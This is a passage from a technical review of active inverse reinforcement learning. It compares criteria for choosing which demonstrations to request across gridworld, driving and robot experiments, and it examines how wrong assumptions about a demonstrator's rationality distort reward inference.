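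The theorem doesn't predict this advantage. These tasks have 100 reward parameters, and if the demonstrator can reach every state, a single environment leaves at most 20 dimensions undetermined. That makes $d_U$ at least 80, far more than the ten environments, so the bound for taking the environments in turn is lower than the bound for the active learner. Both are only upper bounds, and the active learner did better in practice.

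The second experiment used sets of 100 random mazes with 49 squares and three goals. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that a learner taking the mazes in turn reached after 100. With a warm-up, the active learner took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version that had none.

### Learning from mazes that nobody can solve

In these experiments, the active learner often chose mazes where walls cut off every goal. Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that unsolvable mazes "yield no information at all" and that their rule has the advantage of generally avoiding them.

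But the demonstrator's behaviour can be informative even when no goal is within reach. If the demonstrator wanders around an open area at random, none of its squares can be much better than the rest. Suppose the learner thinks a corner square is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator next to the corner can step into it or away from it, and either step ends the task. With $\beta = 2$, the demonstrator enters the corner 88% of the time if it is worth 1 and 50% of the time if it is worth 0. Observing this choice once provides 0.09 nats of information on average.

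The expected regret in this maze is zero because stepping into the corner is optimal under both rewards. A learner that chooses its questions by expected regret would therefore never ask here, even though the answer could matter in another maze, where the apprentice has to choose between the corner and a distant goal.

A demonstrator who can't move at all provides no information. Kleine Buening and colleagues included one environment that allowed no movement in their continuous maze task, and their learner consistently avoided it.

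### Why skipping the warm-up helped

The proof needs a warm-up because the curvature depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know yet. The guarantee therefore applies only once the accumulated information exceeds a threshold in every direction, and this threshold grows with the fourth power of the task's length.

The threshold is far too high for practical use. The experiments used tasks of 100 steps, $\eta = 20$ and one demonstration per round. At 90% confidence, the condition for the sets of ten environments can't hold before about 800 million rounds, even if every environment has the highest curvature the theory allows. Villin and colleagues instead set the warm-up to a third of the demonstrations. With 100 mazes and 100 demonstrations, the warm-up doesn't visit every maze once. The experiments therefore support the selection rule but don't test the guarantee.

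Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may replace the warm-up. When they skip the warm-up, they add a small constant to the accumulated information to avoid dividing by zero. Any direction without data then has a very high information gain, so the learner soon picks an environment that provides data about it. A learner that takes the environments in turn also covers every direction, but it uses many demonstrations on environments that provide information it already has.

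A poor early estimate of the reward may also do less harm than the proof allows for. The size of the curvature depends on the reward, but whether it is zero in a given direction depends only on the environment. So even with a completely wrong estimate, the learner can tell which parts of the reward it can't learn from an environment.

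## How many demonstrations active selection saves: gridworlds, driving simulators and robots

In some fixed environments, random querying works as well as active selection, while in others it needs about three and a half times as many demonstrations. The saving depends mainly on how much an answer in one state helps the learner in other states, and on how much more informative some questions are than the rest.

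### One answer that settles many states

Lopes and colleagues tested active selection in a 15×15 gridworld where the learner knew everything about the reward except which square held the goal. The learner chose its questions by policy entropy, ten at a time, using 15 sampled rewards close to the most probable one. Over 50 trials, it reached the same policy error as random querying with about a third of the demonstrated actions.

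The position of the goal affects the best action on almost every other square, so an answer anywhere rules out many positions, but some questions rule out far more than others. In the parabola example, four well-chosen answers were enough to find the peak among sixteen gaps. To be sure of the right gap, the learner has to ask at the points bordering it. If it chooses at random among the fifteen points that separate the gaps, without repeating any, it needs 10.3 questions on average. With 1,024 gaps, bisection needs ten questions and random querying needs about 680.

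Asking ten questions at a time probably reduced the saving in the 15×15 grid, because the learner chose all ten questions in a batch before seeing any of the answers. There were 225 possible goals, and four answers with four possible actions each can distinguish 256 cases, so in principle four questions could have been enough.

When the learner has a short list of candidate rewards, the number of states has little effect on how many answers it needs. Melo and Lopes tested GBS-IRL with 500 candidates on a driving simulator with 16,875 states and on the "trap world", a map of 900 squares with rooms that are hard to leave. Over 200 trials, the learner needed about 10 answers to identify the correct candidate in the driving simulator and about 20 in the trap world.

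Ten answers is close to the theoretical minimum. With five actions and a 10% chance of a mistake, an answer can provide at most 1.15 nats, and picking one of 500 equally likely candidates takes 6.2 nats. Even ideal questions would therefore need five or six answers. (Melo and Lopes give the best action a probability of 0.9 and every other action 0.1, which adds up to 1.3 with five actions. This calculation treats 0.1 as the total chance of a mistake.)

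Melo and Lopes suggest that the trap world took longer because its reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. They made the other candidate rewards similarly sparse, so the same actions may have been optimal under many of them across large parts of the map. They compared GBS-IRL only with other active methods in these tests, so the results don't show how many questions it saved over random querying.

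### A separate reward on every square

Active selection no longer had an apparent advantage over random querying when Lopes and colleagues gave every square of a 10×10 grid its own unknown reward between 0 and 1. In these 50 trials, the learner asked two questions per round. Lopes and colleagues explain that the prior treated the squares as independent, so the learner couldn't generalise from the states it had seen to the others. They expect any selection criterion to have at best a mild advantage in such a task.

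How much active selection saves depends on when the experiment stops. Suppose there are 100 unrelated forks and the demonstrator never makes a mistake. An active learner requests one demonstration at each fork, while a random learner sometimes requests another at a fork that has already been demonstrated.

| Forks settled | Active questions | Random questions, on average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
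| 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| 50 | 50 | 69 | 1.4 |
| 90 | 90 | 226 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 519 | 5.2 |

Early on, random querying wastes almost no queries. It does much worse than active selection only when the learner is still uncertain about just a few forks, so a comparison based on short demonstrations could easily miss the difference.

An active learner has another advantage when answers are noisy, because it can ask again where they conflict and move on where they agree. In the earlier example with 64 unrelated forks and $\beta = 2$, an adaptive learner needed about 284 questions to be 90% sure of the whole policy, while a learner that divided its questions as evenly as possible among the forks would need 614. The adaptive learner saves more than half the questions even though an answer at one fork gives no information about the others.

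These effects may help explain why Bajgar and colleagues found clear differences between criteria in 2025, although they also drew each square's reward independently. On their 8×8 grid, both of their information criteria left less regret than the entropy criteria. The demonstrator there was fairly noisy ($\beta = 2$), so a learner could gain by asking again where the answers conflicted. On the 10×10 grid, the demonstrator was more reliable ($\beta = 4$), but tasks could begin in only two states. If the learner's policy visits only 20 of the 100 squares from those states, four-fifths of the questions it asks at random are about squares the policy never reaches.

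The demonstrator's actions on different squares can be related even when the squares' rewards are independent. Q-values include later rewards, so a square with a very high reward can change the best action on many squares around it. An answer on one square can therefore help the learner predict the action on another.

This was also true of the 2009 grid, so it can't explain why the two studies disagree. A more likely reason is how Lopes and colleagues chose and scored their questions. They estimated policy entropy from 40 samples near a single most probable reward, although there were 100 unknown values. They also measured error in the policy, which doesn't necessarily reflect how much return a wrong action loses. A method that avoids mistakes that lose a lot of return, but leaves choices between nearly equal actions unresolved, may score poorly on that measure. The experiments differ in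 too many ways to show which difference matters most.

### Dense and sparse rewards

Active selection can bring little benefit even when answers generalise. Brown and colleagues simulated 8×8 gridworlds in which each square had random values for 48 features, and the learner had to find the weight of each feature. Almost any answer could provide information about many weights. When the learner asked for single actions, ActiveVaR reduced the loss faster than policy entropy or random querying. When the learner asked for critiques of eight-step trajectories, ActiveVaR did only slightly better than choosing starting states at random.

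Brown and colleagues think this was because the dense features and rewards made random critiques informative too. They then built a map with sparse features, a sparse reward and only a few informative starting states. Averaged over ten runs, ActiveVaR's advantage was much larger there. On a similar map with barriers, where tasks could start anywhere, random querying needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

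This figure probably overstates the typical saving, because Brown and colleagues ran these extra tests to highlight cases where ActiveVaR does much better than random querying. They also measured the worst-case loss, which ActiveVaR aims to reduce and which random querying reduces slowly. At the 100 unrelated forks, the worst-case loss stays high until the learner has asked at every fork, which takes a random learner 5.2 times as many questions as an active one. Halving the average loss takes a random learner only 1.4 times as many.

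Melo and Lopes found a similar pattern when the learner asked for the reward of a state instead of an action. On a 19×10 grid where only the goal had a reward, the learner made slow progress with both active and random querying, although active querying had some advantage. They then used potential shaping to spread information about the goal across the map. With the shaped reward, the learner found the right policy very quickly even with random querying, so active querying could save few queries.

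In the table-setting experiments by Brown and colleagues, some questions were also much more useful than others. In one experiment, the learner had to place a vase in the centre of a table without putting it on any of four other objects. In the other, it had to put a spoon in a bowl on a table with six distracting objects. The reward depended on how close the item was to each object and to nine fixed points on the table, so the vase task had 13 unknown weights.

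For each query, the learner generated 50 layouts by moving one object at a time and requested a demonstration in the layout with the highest 0.95-VaR. Brown and colleagues ran 100 trials and measured placement error on 200 new layouts. The errors were smaller than when the learner chose layouts at random. The 0.95-VaR stayed above the largest actual error and came closer to it with more demonstrations.

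A random layout could waste a demonstration here. Suppose the first demonstration doesn't show whether the vase belongs in the centre or above a cup that happens to be there. Only a layout that moves the cup can settle this. If each random layout moves one of four objects, it takes four layouts on average to get one that moves the cup. But if the learner can compare 50 such layouts before asking for the next demonstration, at least one of them will almost certainly move it.

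### Which criterion asks the best questions

The choice of criterion matters most when mistakes in some states affect the apprentice's return much more than mistakes in others. Cohn and colleagues compared expected myopic gain, policy entropy and random querying in a puddle world with 441 states. Each of two special regions could be a goal or a puddle in any of 25 places, which gave 2,500 candidate rewards. The task always began in the same state, and the learner asked up to five questions.

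| Discount factor | Weight of a reward ten steps away | Expected myopic gain compared with policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0000001 | Better throughout |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | Better after questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Smaller difference; worse after questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | Better again |

Expected myopic gain did best after the first question at every discount factor, as the theory predicts. At a discount factor of 0.2, policy entropy did about as well as random querying because it often selected states too far away to affect the return. The losses in that test were tiny, though, at less than 0.001.

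At a discount factor of 0.99, both nearby and distant states mattered, so ignoring the starting state was less of a disadvantage for a learner. At 0.999, the apprentice's return depended mostly on where it ended up, so policy entropy did relatively worse because it still split the questions between the goal and the puddle.

Bajgar and colleagues found a comparable result on the 10×10 grid with two starting states. ActiveVaR, like Reward-EIG, did worse there than visit-weighted PAC-EIG but about as well as PAC-EIG without the weights. The advantage therefore came from taking into account where the apprentice would go, not from measuring regret instead of reward. When tasks could begin anywhere on the 8×8 grid, ActiveVaR roughly matched the information criteria, even though it tends to ask too early on a route.

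Criteria differ less on small tasks with no particular structure. On random decision processes with ten states and five or ten actions, Melo and Lopes compared GBS-IRL with expected myopic gain and with imitation query-by-committee, which queries the states where the candidates' recommended actions have the highest entropy. GBS-IRL was slightly better at identifying the correct actions, but this made little difference to the return. With 50 or 100 states, query-by-committee fell further behind as the number of actions increased. Melo and Lopes attribute this to the fact that it measures disagreement over all the actions, when the learner needs only one good action per state.

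### Computing time

A better criterion for choosing questions can lead to worse ones if it is too slow to evaluate many of them. Cohn and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with infinitely many states, where the learner could only compare randomly generated questions. The learner had 1,000 candidate rewards and had to find out how the operator felt about colliding with other cars, tailgating them and trailing behind them.

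In about two seconds, the learner could score 400 questions using policy entropy but only two using expected myopic gain. The chance that a random set of questions includes at least one of the best tenth is 19% for two questions and 81% for 16, and with 400 it is practically certain. When the learner could ask only one question, expected myopic gain did better than policy entropy if the learner had at least three seconds to choose. Policy entropy did better with less time, but extra time didn't improve its results.

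When the learner could ask only one question, the hybrid method, which filters questions by policy entropy before scoring them by expected myopic gain, did at least as well as either method alone at every time limit. Cohn and colleagues then let the learner ask up to seven questions. The hybrid scored 16 questions by policy entropy and two by expected myopic gain. This took only 4% longer than scoring two by expected myopic gain alone, and it led to lower losses than either method alone did in about the same time. Scoring four questions by expected myopic gain eventually did better, but took twice as long.

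Computing time is also the reason to prefer ActiveVaR to ARC, the information-based method for critiques. Brown and colleagues found that ARC reduced the loss more per critique in the dense gridworlds, but it took 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR and 0.0015 for random querying. They describe the difference between ARC and ActiveVaR as three orders of magnitude, although these timings differ by a factor of about 86,000.

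At that rate, choosing 20 critiques with ARC takes almost five hours, which is too slow if a person has to wait beside a robot. ARC would make more sense if the person answered one question a day, since the computation could run overnight.

### Larger tasks with a distribution over Q-values

IRL already works on a large scale when the learner doesn't choose its data. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) mention its use in Google Maps and in vehicles driving through heavy traffic. But these systems generally estimate a single reward, so they have no posterior for scoring questions. Sampling methods provide a posterior but are too slow for large tasks.

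Their own method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to represent the posterior:

1. For each state and action, the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for the Q-value, along with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that describes the pair.
2. Pairs with similar embeddings get highly correlated Q-values. Together with the means and standard deviations, the correlations define a joint normal distribution over any set of Q-values.
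3. The reward follows from the Q-values by subtracting the discounted value of the next state:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

4. Training makes the demonstrated actions probable while keeping the implied rewards close to the prior. The network minimises

$$-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\ln p(a \mid s) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big),$$

where $q(r)$ is the network's distribution over rewards and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

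The largest of several normal variables isn't normally distributed, so QVIRL approximates the maximum in step 3 with a normal distribution, taking the actions two at a time. It also approximates the demonstrator's action probabilities, because there is no known exact formula for the average of the Boltzmann formula over normal Q-values.

The correlations matter because the demonstrator responds only to differences between Q-values. Suppose two actions have Q-values whose means differ by 1, each with a variance of 10, and $\beta = 2$. If their correlation is 0.95, the variance of the difference is only 1, and QVIRL's approximation predicts that the demonstrator will choose the action with the higher mean 79% of the time. If the network ignored the correlation, the variance of the difference would be 20 and the prediction would fall to 60%, so the learner would greatly overestimate its uncertainty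 about the choice.

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL's posterior on 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, with five short demonstrations in each. They compared it with the posteriors from AVRIL and from ValueWalk, a sampling method that served as the reference. An accurate 90% interval should contain the true reward 90% of the time. QVIRL's intervals contained it 90.1% of the time, ValueWalk's 88.8% and AVRIL's only 52.1%. An overconfident posterior like AVRIL's is a particular problem for active learning, because the learner may skip a useful question whose answer it wrongly treats as known.

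The active-learning test on gridworlds used the Reward-EIG criterion with all three posteriors, so any difference came from the posterior. The learner could ask for up to 30 five-step trajectories. QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries. AVRIL has no distribution over Q-values, so Bajgar and colleagues had to solve a decision process for every reward they sampled from it. That would be impractical in a larger task or one with unknown transition probabilities.

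The other test of active selection used Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing simulation with continuous states. The learner began with one expert trajectory and chose each starting state from 100 candidates. The expert then demonstrated ten steps from that state. Over ten runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random querying.

This is the best evidence so far that these criteria can work outside small gridworlds. However, all the candidate states came from the expert's own data, so the learner could ask only about situations the expert had reached. If a skilled pilot never tips the craft far to one side, the learner can't ask how to recover from that position. This limit is important because one of the main reasons to choose demonstrations actively is to learn about rare, dangerous situations.

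Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on a highway simulator and two Atari games, but they report active-learning results only for the gridworlds and Lunar Lander. On the highway task, active selection could have saved very few demonstrations, because every method reached the expert's level with three trajectories. The Atari results show that QVIRL can learn from raw images with 20 demonstrations, but they don't show whether it can choose useful ones.

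### Who answered the questions

In every comparison described here, a program answered the learner's questions. In the gridworlds of both papers by Bajgar and colleagues, that program was a Boltzmann demonstrator, and the learner used the same model to interpret its answers. Melo and Lopes likewise gave the learner the exact noise level. These experiments test how well a criterion chooses questions when the learner's model of the demonstrator is correct.

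In their driving simulator, Cohn and colleagues could compute only an approximate policy for the simulated operator, so the operator sometimes chose actions that were not the best under its own reward. They set $\beta$ to 40, which treats the operator's answers as highly reliable but allows some inconsistency.

The three-lane driving task by Brown and colleagues was the only one with human demonstrations, which the researchers gave themselves. They steered a car with a keyboard, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. As they added demonstrations, the states with the highest 0.95-VaR shifted towards rare situations that earlier demonstrations hadn't covered. This is the desired behaviour, but the experiment had no known reward for measuring the loss and no other method for comparison. Brown and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that ActiveVaR outperforms standard active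 methods on simulated driving.

Brown and colleagues also make this claim about table setting, where the only comparison was with random layouts. They generated the demonstrations from a reward they had written, so they didn't have to move the objects by hand for every query. They used a real robot only at the end, to check the learned weights in a variety of layouts.

With a human demonstrator, the learner would also have to present each question in a form the person can understand. In Cohn and colleagues' driving simulator, a state is a list of 68 numbers that describe lanes and predicted collisions. They suggest showing the state as a short video clip or an annotated picture, and leave tests with a human operator to future work.

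## The assumption that demonstrators answer consistently

People may not answer by the formula that the simulated demonstrators followed. To multiply the probabilities of their answers together, the learner relies on five premises:

1. The demonstrator has one reward, and it doesn't change between questions.
2. The learner knows the rationality coefficient, β, and it is the same in every state.
3. Mistakes are independent, so a demonstrator who errs once is no more likely to make the same mistake again.
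4. Mistakes are rarer the more they cost.
5. The demonstrator would act the same way without the question.

A demonstrator can violate one of these conditions and satisfy the rest. Depending on which one fails, the learner may waste a few questions or become more certain of the wrong reward with every answer.

### When the assumed β is wrong

Suppose the learner assumes β = 2 at the fork but the true value is 0.5. The demonstrator then goes the wrong way 38% of the time, instead of the 12% the learner expects. Two wrong answers in a row occur 14% of the time, instead of the expected 1.4%. They leave the learner 98% sure of the wrong reward, whereas with the correct β the same answers would make it only 73% sure.

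Either way, the apprentice would now take the wrong turn, but a learner that is 73% sure would keep asking. Suppose the learner stops once the 0.95-VaR of its regret is zero, which at the fork means being at least 95% sure which way is better. It then needs a lead of two answers in one direction if it assumes β = 2, but six if it assumes β = 0.5.

| Assumed β | True β | Questions asked, on average | Chance of stopping with the wrong direction |
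|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 22 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7.9 | 0.0006% |

In the first two rows, the learner reports the same 98% confidence when it stops. If it assumes too low a β, it asks a reliable demonstrator about five unnecessary questions, and if it assumes too high a β, it is wrong more than a quarter of the time with an unreliable one. At the fork, these errors come entirely from stopping too early, and more questions would correct them because the unreliable demonstrator still goes the right way more than half the time.

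In simulated gridworlds, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) also found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). They compared a learner that always assumed β = 1 with one that first estimated β from answers about rewards it already knew. When demonstrators were very unreliable, so β = 1 was too high, the fixed value led to much higher regret, while the estimated value did about as well as the true one. Bajgar and colleagues gave QVIRL wrong values of β and also report that a slight underestimate seems better than an overestimate.

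Ghosal and colleagues explain this by noting that the probability of a single mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. At the fork, that probability is 0.38 for β = 0.5, 0.12 for β = 2 and 0.007 for β = 5, so the same mistake is much stronger evidence against the true reward if the learner assumes a reliable demonstrator.

They also argue that a low β is harmless when the demonstrator is perfect, because the true reward is then always among the best explanations of the answers. Their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim isn't true in general. If going left at the fork is better by 1 under the true reward and by 5 under another candidate, a demonstrator who always goes left will make the other candidate look more probable. But the apprentice would still go left, so their advice to err on the low side works in this example.

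### The choice of question also depends on β

Underestimating β is less safe when the learner chooses between kinds of question. In one test by Ghosal and colleagues, the simulated person gave poor demonstrations (β = 0.1) but was very good at comparing two trajectories (β = 10). A learner that assumed β = 1 for both underestimated how reliable the comparisons were, and using the correct β to choose the questions made a large difference. In another test, where β = 1 was too high for every kind of answer, the β used to interpret the answers had a significant effect.

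The best kind of question can depend on β even if β is the same for every kind. Suppose one of sixteen routes is worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the learner knows that the good route is one of a particular four. With β = 5, a free choice among all sixteen gives 1.17 nats of information on average, while a comparison between two of the four gives 0.33. With β = 0.5, the free choice gives 0.008 nats and the comparison 0.015. The comparison is more informative at the lower β because it leaves out the twelve routes that the learner already knows are worthless, and an unreliable demonstrator given a free choice usually picks one of those.

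Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β from the other four rewards improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations. It mattered less for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the learner could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. The researchers assigned the rewards, so the study doesn't show whether people have one stable reward of their own.

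### When the demonstrator repeats a mistake

Now suppose β is correct, but the demonstrator has misread a sign at the fork and always goes left, although right is better. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong reward by 7.4. After three answers the learner is 99.8% sure that the wrong reward is correct, and after five the odds are 22,000 to 1. Assuming a lower β only delays this. With β = 0.5, each answer multiplies the odds by 1.65, and the learner is more than 95% sure of the wrong reward after six.

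A more cautious learner could allow for the possibility that the demonstrator permanently confuses the two directions. If it gives this a probability of 10%, no number of identical answers can make it more than 90% sure. That limit is correct, but a learner that must be 95% sure before it stops asking would never stop without evidence from another source.

Independent errors are much easier to handle. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) simulated a supervisor whose labels were random 30% of the time. Both training methods they compared needed more data as a result but still reached the supervisor's expected performance.

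Biases in planning produce repeated mistakes too. Suppose the parcel at the depot is worth 2 to the courier and delivering next door is worth 1. With the learner's discount factor of 0.9, the drive to the depot is worth 1.8. But a short-sighted courier with a discount factor of 0.1 values the drive at only 0.2 and delivers next door 83% of the time. If the learner is deciding whether the parcel is worth 2 or nothing, each delivery next door multiplies the odds that it is worthless by 5.2. An occasional drive to the depot lowers those odds, but more answers still tend to make the learner surer that the courier doesn't want the parcel.

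The harm comes from the mismatch between the courier and the learner's model. If the learner knew the courier was short-sighted, each delivery next door would multiply the odds by only 1.06. *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference* (2021) compares learning from an irrational person whom the learner models correctly with learning from one whom it models incorrectly.

Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted, who cared too much about the most intense moment of a trajectory, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Estimating β reduced regret for the first two kinds but didn't help with optimism. Even where it helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better.

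A designer can sometimes detect a demonstrator's bias from a poor fit. When simulated demonstrators were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no reward came close to explaining their behaviour. But for a very short-sighted demonstrator, some rewards explained the behaviour almost perfectly, and the learner still did worse than one that was given the bias. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the model of the demonstrator is right.

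### When costly mistakes are common

The Boltzmann formula gives almost no probability to mistakes that lose a lot of reward. At the high-stakes fork, where the wrong way loses 10, the probability of a mistake is two in a billion if β = 2. But a person who panics, or has never been in the situation before, might easily go wrong 5% of the time.

Suppose left is better and the learner is 90% sure of it, but the person answers "right". Under the Boltzmann formula, the learner then puts the odds that right is better at more than 50 million to 1. It has no reason to ask again, because the 0.95-VaR is zero and another answer is expected to add almost no information. If the learner had allowed for a 5% error rate, it would be 68% sure that right is better and would ask again.

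One repair is to set a floor on the probability of a mistake. With a floor of 5% and two actions, no answer can multiply the odds by more than 19. The learner would then sometimes have to confirm answers it would otherwise have accepted.

### Skills and attention that vary

A demonstrator using an unfamiliar system may improve over time. If someone at the fork goes left three times before finding out that right is better, the learner needs five answers of "right" to assign 98% probability to right being better, instead of the two it would have needed without the early mistakes.

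*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) reports that assuming fixed behaviour harms inference when the demonstrator is still learning. In most cases, modelling the demonstrator as learning was enough, even with the wrong learning parameters. In several domains, learning demonstrators were more informative than fixed ones because they could reveal differences between rewards that fixed ones would not. For example, an expert who already knows the best of three actions may never show which of the other two is better, whereas a beginner may try both and go back to one of them.

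A change in the reward itself is harder to handle. A passenger who wants speed in the morning and comfort in the evening might choose each route half the time. A learner that ignores the time of day can't distinguish this from having no preference. The designer could include the time of day in the state, but only if they suspected that it mattered.

People also neglect some things while they concentrate on others. Someone steering a robot arm may keep a cup level but forget how close it is to a laptop. A learner with a single rationality coefficient β would conclude that the laptop doesn't matter. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) therefore gives each feature of the task its own coefficient, which is close to zero for a feature the demonstrator neglected. The robot can then ask about that feature.

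*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons between two trajectories. The robot tries to direct the person's attention to particular features, and it sets the β coefficients before it asks, based on what it expects the person to notice. This makes the question more useful if the person cooperates. If the person ignores the prompt, the robot has overestimated β for the feature it was asking about.

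### How people answer a robot's questions

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach a humanoid robot three skills: pouring cereal, adding salt to a salad and pouring a soft drink. The robot asked three kinds of question. In a label query, it performed a motion and asked whether the motion was acceptable. In a demonstration query, it moved its arm to a starting position and asked the person to continue from there. In a feature query, it asked about one aspect of the task, such as whether it could pour from different heights.

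| Kind of question | Time for the robot to ask | Time for the person to answer | People who ranked it easiest | People who ranked it hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 | 4 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 | 7 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 | 7 |

People took seven times as long to answer with a demonstration as with a label. The ratio falls below two if the robot's time is included, because the robot has to perform the whole motion before anyone can label it. The differences in how easy people found the questions were not statistically significant.

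Some answers would have misled a learner that took them literally. One participant said yes, then explained in the questionnaire that the motion would only work with a full box of cereal. Another couldn't answer yes or no to a question about pouring height because "it depended". A few people didn't understand a feature question until the experimenter repeated it. The study didn't score the answers for accuracy, so it has no error rates for the different kinds of question.

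Questions can also change how people behave as teachers. In an earlier study, *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010), people found a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions. But Cakmak and Thomaz note that people sometimes ignore a question they think is bad. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* adds, citing the 2010 study, that a robot that asks constantly makes the interaction undesirable. A learner that scores each question as if the person will certainly answer it doesn't account for these reactions.

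### Does choosing the questions make the answers worse?

Active selection could make inconsistent answers a bigger problem. The learner looks for situations that earlier demonstrations didn't cover, and the demonstrator may have little practice in them. The learner may also present these situations without the events that led up to them. If so, premises 2 and 4 are most likely to fail in the situations the learner asks about.

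Efficient questioning also leaves out the redundant questions that would expose a mistake. In the parabola example, suppose the demonstrator wrongly answers "left" at 0, although the peak is between 0.1 and 0.2. A learner that uses bisection and trusts this answer asks next at −0.4, −0.2 and −0.1. The correct answer each time is "right", which doesn't contradict the first answer, so the learner concludes that the peak is between −0.1 and 0. A question at 0.1 would have revealed the conflict, but the learner doesn't ask it because it has already ruled out everything to the right of 0.

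Laskey and colleagues provide some evidence from real people, although their robot was learning to imitate actions rather than infer a reward. Ten students taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster. In the human-led method, they steered the arm through the whole task with a game controller. In the robot-led method, they did this for only the first 20 of 60 trajectories. For the rest, the robot acted by itself, and the student watched a video at half speed and marked with a mouse what it should have done. Policies trained with the human-led method succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for the robot-led method.

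The robot-led method took the arm into awkward positions that the students would have avoided, which fits the argument against active selection. But it also made the students answer in a less natural way. A follow-up test helps to separate the two explanations. Five of the students steered the arm through five demonstrations each, then tried to reproduce their own movements with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of movements was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending or retracting the arm. The students had just handled these ordinary situations themselves, so rarity can't explain the disagreement, and the way of asking was enough to cause it.

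This supports the usual reply to the argument, which is to ask for something people can do well. Bajgar and colleagues prefer whole trajectories for this reason, and a critique requires only a judgement. But a trajectory can make a misunderstanding more harmful. On the route with two junctions and one preference, a demonstrator who misreads the situation goes the wrong way twice. The learner treats this one mistake as two independent answers and multiplies the odds by 54.6. A long trajectory could repeat the error many more times.

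Actively chosen questions aren't always harder to answer. *CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs environments and pairs of trajectories for people to compare. In a study with 25 participants, people found its questions less mentally demanding and easier to evaluate than those of the baseline methods. However, comparisons are among the easier questions to answer, and the participants were told what to prefer. None of these studies measured whether people make more mistakes as a question's expected information rises, so the argument that they do is plausible but unproven.

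### What the remedies cost

The learner can infer β together with the reward instead of assuming a value. If it considers β values of 0.5 and 2 equally likely at the fork, two identical answers make it 88% sure which way is better, and it needs four in a row to pass 95%. This works only because the learner knows that the two directions differ in value by 1. Without a known reward scale, it couldn't determine β.

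Joint inference also treats a repeated mistake as evidence that the demonstrator is reliable. After four identical wrong answers, the probability that β is 2 rises from 50% to 78%.

Ghosal and colleagues avoid the scale problem by asking people to act on rewards that are already given to the learner. They collected 20 answers of each kind before starting on the unknown reward. At forks like the one above, 20 answers would usually be enough to distinguish a β of 0.5 from a β of 2. The person would make at least six mistakes 83% of the time if β is 0.5, but only 2.5% of the time if it is 2. However, those 20 answers provide no information about the unknown reward. People may also act differently when they pursue someone else's goal, and the researchers acknowledge that such calibration can be difficult in some settings.

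Asking the same question again is simpler and averages out independent mistakes, but it is less useful when the person remembers their first answer. After one "left" at the fork, the learner expects to gain 0.149 nats from asking again, but an answer repeated from memory provides none. A rephrased question has a better chance of exposing a misunderstanding, though none of these studies tested how often it does. *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* mentions 2009 work by Rosenthal and colleagues on getting more accurate answers by adding context, or the robot's own uncertainty, to a question. Repeating or rephrasing a question takes more of the demonstrator's time.

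Allowing people to say "I don't know" could greatly reduce the number of questions needed. A person who knows the right answer 24.5% of the time and otherwise guesses will be right 62% of the time, the same as a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 0.5. If the person must always answer, each question provides an average of 0.030 nats. If the person can admit to not knowing, every definite answer is correct, and the average rises to 0.170 nats per question. Cakmak and Thomaz similarly recommend that robots be able to interpret answers such as "sometimes" and "possibly".

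The learner then needs a rule for what to do after "I don't know". If this answer is equally likely under every reward, it changes neither the belief nor the question's score, so the learner would ask the same question again, as in the problem with the jail. If people give this answer mainly when two actions are close in value, it provides information, but the learner needs a model of when people give it.

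The most direct protection against a repeated mistake is to ask another person. If one person in ten has the directions confused, a learner that keeps asking the same person can never be more than 90% sure. Asking different people can make it more certain than that, provided that their confusions are unrelated. People who read the same misleading sign will all make the same mistake.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) combines answers from several people who share one reward but differ in skill, using a β that varies by person and state. This suits a group in which one person is good at parking and another at merging. However, it adds many unknowns and assumes the answers are independent given those unknowns, which fails if people improve while demonstrating. If the people actually want different things, a model with a shared reward can only represent their disagreement as a lack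 of skill.

Villin and colleagues take a different approach in an appendix, where they accept that the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong and bound the consequences. The demonstrator may be a little mistaken about the objective, or more or less random than the learner assumes. The limit on the apprentice's loss in environment $P$ then becomes, up to a constant factor,

$$g_k(P)\,C_k + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}},$$

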